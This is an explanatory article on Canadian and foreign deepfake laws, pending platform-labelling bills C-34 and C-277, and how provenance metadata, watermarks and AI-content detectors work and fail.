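South Korea's election rule is stricter than Canada's. Since 29 January 2024, the Public Official Election Act has banned making or spreading realistic AI-generated images, sound or video for election campaigning during the 90 days before a vote. Offenders face up to seven years in prison or a fine of up to 50 million won (about C$50,000).

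Unlike Canadian prosecutors, those in South Korea don't have to prove an intent to mislead. A candidate who campaigns with an openly artificial avatar of themselves can break the rule if the avatar looks real enough, and a label is no excuse. Before the 90 days begin, campaigners may use such content as long as they label it. (Labelling by AI companies comes under a separate statute, the AI Basic Act.)

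The rule is easier to enforce because officials only have to decide whether a clip is realistic, AI-made and part of a campaign, without considering its maker's intent. South Korea's National Election Commission counted 388 violations around the April 2024 general election and more than 10,000 around the June 2025 presidential election. It handled most of the 2024 cases by asking for the posts to be deleted. The increase might mean that the ban deters few people, but cheaper generators and more thorough searches would also raise the count. The count also includes clips that deceived nobody, because the rule doesn't require deception.

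### Do these laws threaten satire and reporting?

Critics of deepfake bans worry most about political speech. The Department of Justice Canada's Charter statement on the election bill, *Bill C-25* (2026), notes that freedom of expression covers any activity that conveys meaning, apart from violence or threats of it. Even a deceptive deepfake is therefore protected by default, and the government has to justify restricting it. In 1992, the Supreme Court of Canada struck down a general offence of spreading false news, which is one reason to doubt that Parliament could ban all misleading deepfakes.

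In testimony on Bill C-65, an earlier attempt to amend the election law, law professor Michael Pal similarly said that lawmakers "should be very careful" with limits on political expression (openparliament.ca). But he welcomed the bill's clarification that the law covers deepfakes.

California banned materially deceptive election content in the months before a vote and allowed parody only with a disclaimer. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody campaign video with a cloned voice of Kamala Harris, sued, and in October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of the law. One problem was that the required disclaimer would have filled the screen, and a label like that can undermine a parody almost as much as a ban.

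Canadian satirists don't have to label their deepfakes, but the exception in section 480.1 protects them only if they can establish that the work was "manifestly" parody or satire. BetaKit describes a disinformation deepfake in which Carney seems to call for a ban on cars. A deadpan comedian could have made the same clip, and some viewers would have believed it, so the comedian might have to persuade a judge that it was obviously a joke.

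That would be an unusual prosecution, because the Crown has to prove an intent to mislead. A comedian who expects the audience to get the joke has no such intent, and neither does a reporter who shows a clip to debunk it. The sexual deepfake offence has no satire exception, but it is hard to think of political commentary that needs a photorealistic nude of a real person. The objection is much stronger against the South Korean ban, which applies regardless of intent, and against the Danish proposal, which covers many more subjects.

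### Can they reach anonymous offenders?

A stronger complaint about the Canadian laws is that they will catch very few people. The election offence applies to acts outside Canada, and the Commissioner can now make agreements to share information with foreign authorities, but neither change will identify the owner of a throwaway account. In the newsletter post *start of the fight*, getfactfirst points out that the Commissioner "has no jurisdiction over a server in California", and doubts that the United States will cooperate while its relations with Canada are poor.

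Criminal law will probably work better against sexual deepfakes than against scams. The victim may well know who made the deepfake and be able to give the police a name. The threat of prison may also deter a 19-year-old who thinks of making one as a prank, if he has heard of the law. It is unlikely to deter a professional scammer abroad, who already risks 14 years in prison for fraud.

A removal duty doesn't depend on finding the offender, because it falls on the platform, a known company that usually has money and lawyers. Removing the images gives the victim what they need even if the account's owner is never identified. But a site set up to host such images may ignore every request, and a person who has saved a copy can post it somewhere else the next day.

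It also works better for intimate images than for political videos. When a platform receives a complaint about an intimate image, it doesn't need to know whether the image is real, because sharing it without consent is illegal either way. But if a candidate reports a recording of themselves taking a bribe and calls it a deepfake, the platform has to work out whether that is true before deciding what to do. If it removes every video within 48 hours of a politician's complaint, it will sometimes delete genuine evidence a few days before people vote.

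## What would the bills before Parliament make platforms do?

Two bills before the House of Commons would make platforms label deepfakes. Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, is a government bill from Marc Miller, the Minister of Canadian Identity and Culture, and had its first reading on 10 June 2026. It is a long bill about harmful content and children's safety, including a minimum age of 16 for some accounts, and only a few sections concern labels. Bill C-277, the Regulating the Online Use of Deepfakes Act, is five pages long and deals only with labelling deepfakes. Michael Coteau, a Liberal MP, introduced it on 6 May as a private member's bill, so it is not government policy.

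### What Bill C-34 means by synthetic content

The labelling duty in the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) applies to synthetic content, meaning sounds or images of a person, object, place, entity or event made "by electronic or mechanical means" that people are likely to mistake for an authentic recording.

Those means include AI, ordinary editing software and, taken literally, a camera. Suppose an actor who looks like Mark Carney films himself announcing that the banks will close on Monday. No software has altered the footage, but viewers could easily mistake it for a recording of Carney. The drafters probably didn't have lookalikes in mind, and the regulations could exclude them.

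The breadth makes sense because a platform doesn't have to prove which software somebody used, and a fake made by hand is just as misleading. However, the familiar notice "AI-generated" would sometimes be false. Under the bill, platforms would label such content "as being synthetic content", which is always accurate but may mean little to someone scrolling on a phone.

The words "likely to be mistaken" narrow the definition a lot, excluding cartoons and the minister's video of the CN Tower taking off. But the bill doesn't specify who has to be likely to make the mistake, and it doesn't define "authentic". It is therefore unclear whether the definition covers a selfie with smoothed skin, which shows a real person at a real party but isn't quite what the camera recorded. Footage of a 2023 wildfire reposted as this morning's fire could mislead residents as badly as a synthetic video, but it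 probably falls outside the definition because it is an authentic recording of a fire.

Platforms would also have to decide whether AI made each clip and whether people would take it for real. Detection software can at best identify AI-made clips, so a platform that relies on it alone will put the notice on many AI-made cartoons.

### The duty to label

Section 37 would require operators of regulated social media services to take "adequate measures", as far as is reasonable for them, to label synthetic content that meets criteria set in regulations. The Digital Safety Commission, a regulator the bill would create, would write those criteria, and until it does, the duty would apparently not apply to any content. The Commission could limit the duty to realistic videos of public figures and emergencies, for instance, or extend it to almost everything in the definition of synthetic content.

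The Commission would also judge whether a platform's measures are adequate and whether it is reasonable to expect them. It would have to consider:

- how well the measures label synthetic content;
- how well they avoid labelling other content by mistake;
- how far it is technically feasible to identify synthetic content;
- the size of the service, including its number of users;
- the operator's technical and financial capacity;
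- any other factor in the regulations.

Mistaken labels deserve their place on this list. During a wildfire, a false label on real footage could persuade a resident to ignore it.

Section 37 requires only adequate measures, so a platform wouldn't break the law merely by missing one deepfake. Section 38 is stricter because platforms must carry out any labelling measures the Commission prescribes by regulation, with no allowance for what is reasonable for the operator. The Commission could use this power to set the label's wording or to make platforms read provenance metadata.

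Cabinet would decide how many users a service needs before the duties apply. It could also designate a smaller service, only if there is a significant risk that people can find "harmful content" on it. The bill lists seven kinds: non-consensual intimate images, child sexual abuse material, content that pushes children towards self-harm, bullying of children, hatred, incitement to violence, and terrorist or violent extremist content. Synthetic content is not on the list, so a small site known for fake disaster videos might not be subject to the labelling duty.

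Companies that make image and video generators would have no duty to mark what their tools produce. The bill does cover large chatbots, but their operators would have different duties, such as reducing the risk that the chatbot poses as a human or gives users harmful content, which could include a sexual deepfake of a real person. A chatbot could still give a user a realistic picture of a burning hillside without marking it. This also weakens the platforms' duty, because what a platform can feasibly identify depends partly on whether the generator marked it.

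The bill doesn't give people a right to contest a label on their own video. Viewers who think a platform is missing deepfakes can write to the Commission, but it doesn't have to rule on their submissions. Each platform would have to publish a digital safety plan that describes its labelling measures and covers the factors listed above, including mistaken labels. Operators may leave confidential technical information out of the public version, so it might not contain error rates.

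### Bots, private messages and searches

Section 39 adds another labelling duty, regardless of how the content was made. Platforms must label harmful content if they have reasonable grounds to believe that outside computer programs have repeatedly posted or shared it and made it more prominent than it would otherwise have been. The section covers text as well as pictures. It excludes child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images because platforms must remove them.

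The label would show that bots had spread a post, but not whether the post was fake. A bot network could spread a fraudulent investment video or a post showing a fake wildfire without triggering section 39, because neither meets the bill's definition of harmful content. Michael Geist has criticised other parts of the bill but called the labelling duties useful in a June post republished as *Everything at Once*.

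None of these duties applies to private messaging, which section 11 defines as a feature for sending content to a limited number of people the sender chooses. If a scammer posts a fake Carney video publicly, the platform may have to label it, but not if the scammer sends the same video in a direct message. If a parent posts a fake video of a teacher in a neighbourhood Facebook group, the post is public if anyone can join the group. A closed group is harder to classify because an administrator, not the parent, decides who sees the video.

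Section 12 doesn't require platforms to search proactively for harmful content, although regulations may require them to block uploads of child sexual abuse material. The exemption from searching doesn't mention synthetic content. The labelling duty in section 37 may therefore in practice require platforms to scan uploads for signs of AI, as far as the technology allows, because they can't label deepfakes they haven't found. Platforms could instead rely on uploaders' declarations and user reports, and the Commission would have to decide whether that was adequate. MPs could resolve the uncertainty by adding synthetic content to the exemption in section 12, but this would weaken the labelling duty.

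### Removal and penalties in Bill C-34

The bill requires platforms to remove sexual deepfakes. When a user flags one, the platform has 24 hours to make it inaccessible in Canada, unless it finds the complaint frivolous, in bad faith or a duplicate. The platform then has to hear from the person who complained and the person who posted the image before it decides. Either can ask it to reconsider. After that, anyone in Canada who has done their best to resolve the matter with the platform can complain to the Commission.

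The bill would make platforms act faster than the US law does, and it would be fairer to uploaders because it would give them a formal right of reply. But a platform would only have to block the image for users in Canada, which British Columbia's tribunal found was not enough in the X case.

A platform that breaks the labelling rules risks an administrative penalty of up to $10 million or 3 percent of its worldwide revenue for the previous year, whichever is greater. For a corporate group with revenue of $200 billion, the maximum would be $6 billion. Each day that a violation continues counts as a separate violation. A platform that can show it took all due care is not liable.

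Failing to label is not itself an offence, but the Commission can order a platform to fix its labelling. If the platform disobeys, prosecutors can charge it, and the maximum fine is $20 million or 5 percent of worldwide revenue, again whichever is greater.

### What Bill C-277 would require

The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-277* (2026) would impose its duties on a much wider group of operators, including anyone who owns or runs an internet streaming service or a platform "that connects to the Internet". Size doesn't matter, so a hobbyist's forum would have the same duties as Facebook. The bill has no exception for private messages. Its duties concern deepfakes that people share through an operator's products or services, so they might also cover an AI video generator that lets users share clips.

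Under section 4, every operator must set up a process to identify any deepfake that people share through its service, including a way for users to report one. Section 5 requires operators to take reasonable steps to make sure each of these deepfakes is "clearly identified as such". Hidden metadata alone would presumably not be enough, but the bill doesn't specify what would.

Besides labelling, section 6 would require operators to take reasonable steps to stop people from sharing any deepfake that "may cause significant harm" to an individual or their interests, and to remove one as soon as feasible after identifying it. Significant harm includes humiliation, damage to a person's reputation or relationships, economic loss and identity theft. This would help the teacher in the fake video, whom neither the 2026 offences nor C-34 clearly protects. But "may" is a low threshold, and the bill doesn't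 give the person who posted the video a chance to reply.

Section 7 of C-277 requires operators to keep the records needed to show whether they are complying. Section 8 makes operators liable to administrative penalties, along with any director or officer who ordered, approved or went along with the violation. C-34's penalty provisions have no equivalent rule for executives. But under C-277, cabinet would decide which duties carry a penalty and how large the penalties are. If cabinet made no regulations, an operator could ignore the whole Act without paying a penalty.

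C-277's definition of a deepfake is narrower than C-34's definition of synthetic content in some ways and wider in others. It covers only a photo, video or audio recording of an individual, and only if someone used AI to replace the person's appearance or voice or to create a recording with their identifiable characteristics. The recording must also be "intended" to appear or sound authentic, whereas C-34's definition depends on whether people are likely to be fooled. A clumsy fake that convinces nobody can therefore be a deepfake under C-277 but not synthetic content under C-34.

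A platform can estimate from a video whether people would believe it, but usually can't know what an anonymous uploader intended. The French text, which has equal legal force, is less explicit about intent and could support a test based on how the recording looks.

C-277's definition of a deepfake doesn't require a lack of consent, although its preamble is about people whose likeness others use without their knowledge or consent. If a company makes a realistic AI double of its chief executive for staff announcements, with the executive's approval, operators still have to identify it as a deepfake. Few viewers would object to a label there, and requiring one seems a small burden.

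### Three clips

If scammers used AI to make a video of Carney recommending an investment platform and it appeared on Facebook, the video would be synthetic content under C-34. Facebook would have to take adequate measures to label it if it met the Commission's criteria. Fraud is not on the list of harmful content, so Facebook could comply by labelling the video and leaving it up.

C-277 deals with this clip much better. The clip shows an identifiable person, the scammers want it to look authentic, and it may cost viewers their savings, so Facebook would have to remove it as soon as feasible. But if the scammers had used ordinary editing software to stitch together real speeches, C-34 would still apply and C-277 wouldn't.

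Suppose someone posts an AI-made video of flames coming over a ridge towards Kelowna, with no people in it. C-34's definition of synthetic content includes places and events, so it covers the video if it is convincing. C-277 doesn't cover the video because it isn't a recording of an individual. It would if the uploader added a cloned voice of the mayor ordering an evacuation, although the pictures might frighten residents just as much without it. Neither bill would require a platform to remove the original video, so residents could expect a label at most.

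The last clip is a parody in which Carney rides a polar bear into the House of Commons and lectures MPs on interest rates. C-34 doesn't require a label because nobody is likely to mistake the clip for a real recording. A deadpan parody that fools many viewers would need a label, since C-34's labelling duty has no exception for satire, although the Commission could write one into its criteria.

Whether C-277 would require a platform to remove the polar bear clip depends on what it means to intend a recording to appear authentic. If the maker has to want viewers to believe the clip, it is not a deepfake. If the maker only has to want Carney's face and voice to look and sound right, it is a deepfake, and it may well humiliate him, in which case the platform would have to remove it. The first reading is more natural, but a cautious platform might delete the clip anyway because the bill has no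 exception for parody, whereas Parliament's new ban on election deepfakes does.

C-34 is better suited to labelling because it covers scenes without people but not obvious jokes. It offers much less against scams, for which C-277's removal duty is more useful.

### Freedom of expression

On 19 October 2026 the government tabled the Department of Justice's Charter Statement on C-34, *Bill C-34* (2026). The Minister of Justice must prepare a Charter Statement for every government bill. The statement identifies the Charter rights the bill may affect and possible justifications for limiting them, but it is not a legal opinion on whether the bill is constitutional. C-277 doesn't need one because it isn't a government bill, although its removal duty raises harder questions about freedom of expression than C-34's labels do.

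The statement puts freedom of expression first among the rights that C-34 may affect. That freedom protects even deceptive deepfakes, so the government must show that any limit on it is reasonable and justified in a free and democratic society.

Geist (2026) writes in *Making the Case Against Its Own Bill* that the statement largely repeats the one for Bill C-63, an earlier online harms bill, and that the new part concerns the age rules. He criticises that part for citing no evidence, case law or foreign comparisons. Concentrating on the age rules makes sense because they are the more intrusive measure, but it means labelling has had less scrutiny.

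Labels should be fairly easy to justify because they leave the content online and accurately tell viewers that a fake video is fake. A compulsory notice can still limit expression. In 2007 the Supreme Court of Canada accepted that mandatory warnings on cigarette packets limited tobacco companies' expression, but it found the limit justified. A false label on a genuine video would be much harder to defend, especially if it led people to dismiss real footage of police misconduct.

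C-34 has some protection against this. The Commission has to consider freedom of expression when it makes regulations, and mistaken labels count against a platform. The bill's rules on harmful content, pornography and minimum ages also exempt platforms from taking measures that unreasonably or disproportionately limit users' expression. Section 37 lacks this exemption, but a simple amendment could add it.

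Critics also fear that the prospect of large fines will lead platforms to remove lawful posts that the bill doesn't require them to remove. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) describes this fear of "censorship-by-proxy" in relation to hate speech. The blog's answer on the government's behalf is that C-34 puts nobody in jail and lets platforms decide in their safety plans how to deal with hateful posts.

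The same worry applies to synthetic content, though less strongly. Section 37 covers only what is accessible on the service, so a platform that finds labelling difficult could comply by deleting all realistic AI videos. A smaller service with two moderators might do this, but large platforms probably wouldn't, because people like watching these videos and the companies earn money from them.

### How much the bill leaves to regulation

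In *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, his opening remarks to the Heritage committee on 1 December, Geist (2026) counted 50 key decisions that the bill leaves for later, 19 to be made by cabinet and 31 by the Commission. He supported the bill's general approach of holding platforms to account, but complained that it doesn't specify which platforms it covers or what they must do about harmful content.

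Other critics object to the regulator's power. The Justice Centre (2026), a legal advocacy group in Calgary, calls the Commission's powers "sweeping and largely undefined". In *MPs eager to move forward on C-34*, Collins (2026) quotes the Conservative MP Rachael Thomas as seeing "big questions" about the scope of its authority. The digital rights group OpenMedia wants a more independent Commission and safety plans that protect users' rights, according to Schuler's *OpenMedia to CHPC*. These complaints have some force because, until the Commission has at least two members besides its chairperson, the chairperson alone could exercise all its powers, including the power to decide which synthetic content needs a label.

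In its defence, the government says a statute can't settle everything. During the October debate in the House, one MP claimed that a bill covering all these issues would run to 1,500 pages, which Geist (2026) calls implausible in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* A better argument for leaving some of the detail to regulation is that generators and detection tools change quickly, and the Commission can amend a regulation faster than Parliament can amend an Act. The Commission would also have to publish its proposed regulations and let platforms and other interested people comment.

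That argument works well for technical standards, such as which metadata a platform must read, but less well for the criteria in section 37. Those criteria determine whether the duty covers a few kinds of dangerous fakes or every retouched selfie. Parliament could set them now in a paragraph or two, and exempt routine editing and satire at the same time.

Leaving the criteria to the Commission also delays labelling. In the same debate, the Conservative MP Jacob Mantle cited a government estimate that appointing the regulator and having it make regulations, orders or guidance would take 12 to 18 months or more. He was criticizing the age rules, which could start before the Commission is ready, but the labelling duty can't do much until the Commission has written its criteria. Canadians might see no labels under the bill until well into 2028.

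### Where the bills stand

C-34 was before the House of Commons heritage committee in early December 2026, with one day of public testimony left. MediaPolicy.ca expects the committee to consider amendments in the new year. Miller told MPs that he was "open to amendments", but the Liberals have a majority and can vote down any they dislike. Debate so far has mostly been about the age rules and hate speech, so the labelling sections may well pass unchanged.

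The bill would then need to pass a final vote in the House and get the Senate's approval. Even after royal assent, its provisions would take effect only on dates that cabinet chooses, which could differ by section.

C-277 had its first reading on 6 May, and by early December there was no sign that MPs had begun to debate it. Few private members' bills become law. If C-277 did, its duties would apply from royal assent, because it sets no later date, but there would be no penalties until cabinet made the regulations.

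## How do watermarks, provenance metadata and detectors work?

How much content a platform must label under Bill C-34 would depend partly on what it can technically identify. Platforms can look for the watermarks, disclaimers and provenance metadata named in the consultation. They can also run software that estimates from the content alone whether AI made it, and a company with an image generator can compare a picture with records of what its generator produced.

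If a photograph of a wildfire near Kelowna appears on Facebook, a viewer could use provenance metadata to find out which camera took it. A watermark detector could only show whether the picture has one particular company's mark.

### Visible watermarks and disclaimers

A visible watermark is part of the picture, usually a small logo or line of text in a corner. OpenAI's early image generator DALL·E 2 added a row of coloured squares, which users were free to remove. Viewers can see a visible mark without software, but anyone can crop it out. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's paper on its own watermark, adds that AI can now erase visible marks automatically, which is one reason for the interest in invisible ones.

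A disclaimer, such as a notice next to the content or a spoken sentence at the start of an audio clip, needs no special technology, but it is hard to know which posts need one.

### One photograph, from camera to website

When a photojournalist photographs a fire with a camera that supports the C2PA standard, the camera writes several statements about the picture, called assertions. The assertions in the technical specification's example include details of the camera and its location, a small copy of the image, and a hash (C2PA, 2026).

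A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file's data. SHA-256, one of the methods C2PA allows, always produces a 256-bit code, and changing a single pixel changes the code completely. In practice, nobody can make a second picture with the same hash. A C2PA record needs at least two assertions: the hash, which ties the record to the file, and a list of actions such as "created" or "edited" (C2PA, 2025).

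The camera then puts a hash of each assertion into a summary called a claim and signs the claim with a private key, a secret number kept in the device. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which comes in a certificate attached to the record. The public key can't produce new signatures, so a person who alters the claim can't sign the altered version with the camera's key.

If the camera is online, it can also get a time stamp from a service that confirms the exact file existed at that moment. Without a time stamp, the record stops being valid when its certificate expires. A photographer with no mobile signal can add the time stamp later, as long as the certificate is still valid.

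When a newsroom editor crops and brightens the picture, the pixels change, so the camera's hash no longer matches. Editing software that supports C2PA makes a new record with a new hash, a list of the edits and a new signature, and keeps the camera's record alongside it. If the editor uses an AI tool to remove a power line, the software can record that AI made the edit.

Readers can't check the camera's record as thoroughly as the newest record, because the file usually no longer contains the original picture. Under C2PA, the editing software checks the original when the editor opens it and stores the result, so readers depend on the software having done that correctly.

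The newspaper's website resizes the photo and adds a signed record of its publication. Someone who handles the photo can delete a sensitive assertion, such as the photographer's exact location, but has to record that something was removed.

A reader can now check the photo with software that recalculates the hash, tests the signature and reports whether the record is well-formed, valid or trusted. A well-formed record follows the standard's rules. A valid record also has not changed since it was signed, and its certificate was in force and unrevoked at that time. A trusted record is a valid record whose certificate comes from an issuer on the software's trust list.

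Anyone can make a certificate, so C2PA keeps an official trust list of the authorities approved to issue them. A scammer could use their own certificate to sign a fake picture as "Kelowna Fire News", and the record would be valid but not trusted. A company that wants a certificate from one of these authorities for its camera or app has to show that the product meets security requirements.

An older, interim list closed to new entries on 1 January 2026. Signatures made under it still count, but C2PA planned to show them with a disclaimer on its own checking site. Other organisations also keep lists. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, has an *Origin Verified News Publishers List* that includes Agence France-Presse and the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. Two apps that use different lists can therefore give different results for the same photograph.

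### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows who signed the record and that the signed parts of the file haven't changed since, but not that the scene is real. Someone could display an AI-generated image of a wildfire on a good monitor and photograph the screen with a C2PA camera. The camera would accurately record when it took the photo, and the record would pass every check even though the wildfire was fake.

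A real photograph of the 2023 fires could also have valid credentials but a caption that misdates it to this morning. The credentials are more useful in this case, because a reader who opens them can see the date.

In the core standard, the signature belongs to a piece of hardware or software. The photographer's name isn't required, but photographers can add it using an extension. Omitting the name protects people who film police violence, for example, but "signed" then often means only "signed by this model of camera", which may be less informative than readers expect.

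*Public content provenance for organizations*, a December 2025 guide from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and its British counterpart, compares provenance to the work of a notary. The comparison is good as long as readers remember that a notary who witnesses a signature hasn't checked whether the document is accurate, and the guide leaves readers to decide what is true.

The agencies also warn that organisations are unlikely to gain much trust by signing their own records. This seems too pessimistic for a broadcaster that people already know. If viewers trust the CBC, knowing that a clip really came from the CBC helps them, even though the CBC signed it. But self-signing does little for an organisation nobody has heard of.

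They advise that checking has to be simple enough for the general public and fast enough for the event. An election rumour may do its damage before anyone finishes checking it, and in a wildfire even an hour can be too long. They describe cameras that can digitally sign their pictures as a developing but immature technology.

AI companies can use the same format to disclose that a picture is synthetic. The generator's record lists AI as the source and can include the user's prompt. A picture with no record is much harder to interpret. C2PA asks in its explainer whether people should distrust such media, and answers "Maybe." Signing is optional, so the picture could come from an older phone, a generator that doesn't sign its output or a website that dropped the metadata.

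### Invisible watermarks in images, audio and video

Google uses SynthID to watermark the images that its AI systems produce. By October 2025 it had marked more than ten billion images and video frames, according to Gowal and colleagues.

SynthID's image version consists of two neural networks. The encoder takes a finished picture and makes small changes across its pixels. The decoder takes any picture and gives it a score that rises with the evidence of a mark. Google trains the two together on many pictures, adjusting both so that the decoder makes fewer mistakes, under one constraint:

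d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

Here x is the original picture, f(x) is the marked version, d measures how different they look to a person, and ε is the largest difference the designers will accept. During training, the software also crops, rotates, compresses and filters the pictures at random, so the decoder learns to find the mark after ordinary editing.

A larger ε lets the encoder change the picture more, so the watermark can survive more editing but may leave visible flaws. Storing more information in the watermark makes it harder for the mark to be both durable and unnoticeable.

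Google relies on people to judge whether a watermark is visible. Its developers view an original image and a marked copy side by side and guess which is marked. They aim for a success rate close to 50 percent, which is what chance would produce. Gowal and colleagues also had outside raters look for flaws in single pictures made by an image generator. Of the eight watermarks they compared, SynthID-O, a version for partner companies, added the fewest visible flaws.

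The decoder reports a watermark when a picture's score passes a chosen threshold. A lower threshold finds more marked pictures but raises more false alarms. In their main experiment, Gowal and colleagues set the threshold so that about 0.1 percent of unmarked pictures would trigger a false alarm, then applied 30 kinds of everyday edits to 10,000 photographs. SynthID-O detected 99.98 percent of the marked pictures, and the best competing system detected 90.62 percent. With every edit at its harshest setting, the figures were 99.72 and 83.37 percent.

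These are excellent results, but Google was testing its own product and chose the edits itself. They were everyday edits, and a deliberate attempt to remove the mark would be a harder test. Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent is high for the internet, because a platform that checked a billion unmarked pictures would wrongly flag a million of them.

A watermark detector can return "unsure" when a picture's score doesn't clearly fit with those of either marked or unmarked pictures. Suppose Google compares a picture with 9,999 unmarked ones, and only four of them score as high. The estimated probability of such a score without a mark is (4 + 1) / (9,999 + 1), or 0.05 percent, which is low enough to report a mark if the limit is 0.1 percent. The detector makes a similar comparison with marked pictures.

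SynthID-O can also store a 136-bit message, the length of 17 characters of plain text. That is enough for a code identifying a customer or an AI model, but far too little for an editing history. The message is also harder to recover than the mark itself. After the everyday edits, SynthID-O read 99.59 percent of bits correctly. If the errors were independent, all 136 bits would be right only about 57 percent of the time. In practice, errors probably cluster in badly damaged pictures, and extra bits can help correct them. Still, a detector may sometimes find the mark without being able to identify which customer made the picture.

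A watermark that carries a message can identify a generator or point to a fuller record stored elsewhere, so the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's guide is too strict in stating that watermarking is not a provenance mechanism. *Content Credentials* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with the Canadian agency and other partners, describes combining watermarks with C2PA metadata. If a file loses its metadata, a watermark or a fingerprint match can help find a stored copy of that metadata.

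The Canadian guide also says that hidden marks become distorted when someone edits the picture, and that they are of limited use because few parties can detect the changes. Watermarks meant to reveal tampering work this way, but SynthID's designers want its mark to survive editing.

An encoder can mark the individual frames of a video or make changes to audio that listeners don't notice. The same compromise between strength and quality applies, and a quiet recording, like a plain white background in a picture, leaves less room to hide a mark. ISED considers marking comparatively well developed for audio, images and video. But Gowal and colleagues report error rates only for still images, so their figures don't show whether a detector would find a mark in a cloned voice on a phone line.

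A negative result from Google's SynthID detector is weak evidence that a picture is real, because another company's generator may have made it. Google can also choose not to mark some of its own output, such as nearly blank images, on which the mark would be too visible or too fragile.

### Watermarks in text

Text watermarks affect the choice between words that fit about equally well, because a sentence has only a few words and readers notice when one is wrong. An image generator can instead make slight changes to millions of pixels.

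A language model scores every possible next word (strictly, every token, which can be part of a word) and usually picks one with a high score. A watermarking scheme that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023 uses a secret key and the previous word to divide the vocabulary into favoured words and all the others, then adds a small bonus to the score of each favoured word. In a sentence about a fire, this might change the choice from "rapidly" to "quickly". The division changes after every word, so the text doesn't keep repeating the same favoured words.

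The detector needs the key but not the language model. It works out the favoured list at each position, counts how many words are on it, and compares the count with what chance would produce:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

T is the number of words in the passage, γ (gamma) is the share of the vocabulary on the favoured list, and g is the number of favoured words found. A passage would contain about γT favoured words by chance alone. The bottom of the formula is the standard deviation, which measures how much the number of favoured words typically varies by chance.

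In a 200-word passage where half the vocabulary is favoured at each position, a person without the key would use about 100 favoured words, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1. If the detector finds 130, the z-score is 30 / 7.1, or about 4.2. Fewer than 2 in 100,000 unmarked passages would score that high, so the passage very probably has the watermark.

A short passage gives much weaker evidence. In a 40-word product review with the same share of favoured words, 26 out of 40, z is only 1.9. Roughly 3 or 4 percent of reviews written by people would score at least that high, so a shop that deleted every review with such a score would delete many honest ones. With this share of favoured words, a passage needs about 178 words to reach a z of 4.

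Rewriting also weakens the signal. Suppose a student replaces half of the 200 words. The 100 remaining words still include about 65 favoured ones, but the 100 new words include only about 50, as in any human text. The total falls to 115 and z falls to 2.1. The real drop is larger because the list of favoured words depends on the previous word, so changing one word also disturbs the check on the next. Translation replaces nearly every word, so almost no signal remains.

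A model can't watermark its answer when only one wording is correct. If a user asks for the words of "O Canada", the model has to give those words whether they are favoured or not. The formula also treats each word as an independent trial, so if a passage repeats a phrase ten times, the detector will count the same coincidence ten times unless it ignores repeats.

Google's text version of SynthID also uses a secret key, but it chooses each word through a knockout tournament among candidates instead of giving some candidates a bonus. It too is less reliable on short or predictable passages. These limits help explain why ISED describes text watermarks as brittle.

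### Detectors that don't need a mark

Detectors that work without a mark are useful when people who make AI content won't add one. Developers train these detectors on many real and AI-made examples until they can tell the two apart. In video, a detector may learn to look for strange textures or lips that don't match the speech. For text, a common method is to measure how predictable each word is, because chatbots tend to produce more predictable words than people do.

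These detectors produce a score, as watermark detectors do, and somebody has to choose a threshold. But they rely on flaws in generated content rather than a signal that a company added on purpose. Developers are trying to remove those flaws from the next version of their generators, so a detector trained on last year's fakes may miss newer ones.

Gowal and colleagues call such detectors generally less reliable than provenance tools, though they have an interest in promoting their own watermark. Their other objection would apply even to a perfect detector, which could establish that AI made a video of Mark Carney without revealing which company's system produced it.

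Detectors' mistakes can also fall unfairly on some people. A detector that measures predictability may label writing as AI-generated because its sentences are short and simple, as they sometimes are when English is the writer's second language.

### Why most alarms can be false

In a hypothetical example, people post 100,000 wildfire pictures to a platform in one week, and 1,000 of them are AI-made. The platform's detector finds 90 percent of the AI-made pictures and wrongly flags 2 percent of the real ones.

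If a platform's detector correctly flags 900 of 1,000 AI-made pictures and wrongly flags 2 percent of 99,000 real ones, the platform labels 2,880 pictures as AI-made. Of those, 1,980, or more than two-thirds, are real.

The general formula for the share of alarms that are correct is:

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

In this formula, p is the proportion of items that are AI-made, t is the share of those that the detector finds, and f is the share of real items it wrongly flags. If p is 1 percent, t is 90 percent and f is 2 percent, 31 percent of the flagged items are AI-made. If half the items were AI-made, that figure would be 98 percent for the same detector. A company that tests its detector on equal numbers of real and fake pictures can therefore get a result that is a poor guide to how the detector would perform on Facebook.

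An accuracy figure can mislead in the same way. The detector in the example is right about 97,920 of the 100,000 pictures, so its maker could truthfully advertise 98 percent accuracy, but software that never flagged anything would be right about 99 percent of them.

Watermark detectors can also produce a large share of false alarms when few pictures have the mark. Suppose Google's generator made 100 of 100,000 pictures, and the SynthID detector finds all 100. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, it would also flag about 100 pictures without the mark, so about half its alarms would be wrong. This is why Google wants false-alarm rates far below 1 percent.

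A second detector could greatly reduce false labels if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's. If it had the same error rates and the platform labelled only pictures that both flagged, the number of falsely labelled real pictures would drop from 1,980 to about 40, and the platform would still catch 810 fakes. But detectors trained on similar examples tend to make similar mistakes, so the actual gain would be smaller.

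If Parliament passes Bill C-34, the Digital Safety Commission will have to consider how well platforms avoid mistaken labels. It would help the Commission to know what share of a platform's labels are wrong, which the false-alarm rate alone doesn't show.

### Matching against a provider's records

A generator company can also identify its own output by storing a fingerprint of every picture it produces, which is a list of numbers that describes what the picture looks like. Unlike a hash, a fingerprint barely changes when someone crops or compresses the picture. When a suspicious picture turns up, the company calculates the picture's fingerprint and searches its stored fingerprints for a close match.

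Fingerprinting doesn't alter the picture, so the picture loses no quality. But the more fingerprints a company stores, the more likely it is that an unrelated picture will resemble one of them. Suppose each comparison has a one in ten billion chance of a false match, and the comparisons are independent. With a billion stored fingerprints, an unrelated picture has about a 10 percent chance of matching at least one. With ten billion, the chance is about 63 percent.

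Storing fingerprints also costs money, so a company may keep them only for a limited time. If a search finds nothing, the company may have already deleted the entry. Keeping fingerprints longer would reduce this problem but produce more false matches, and some users may not want a lasting record of what they have made.

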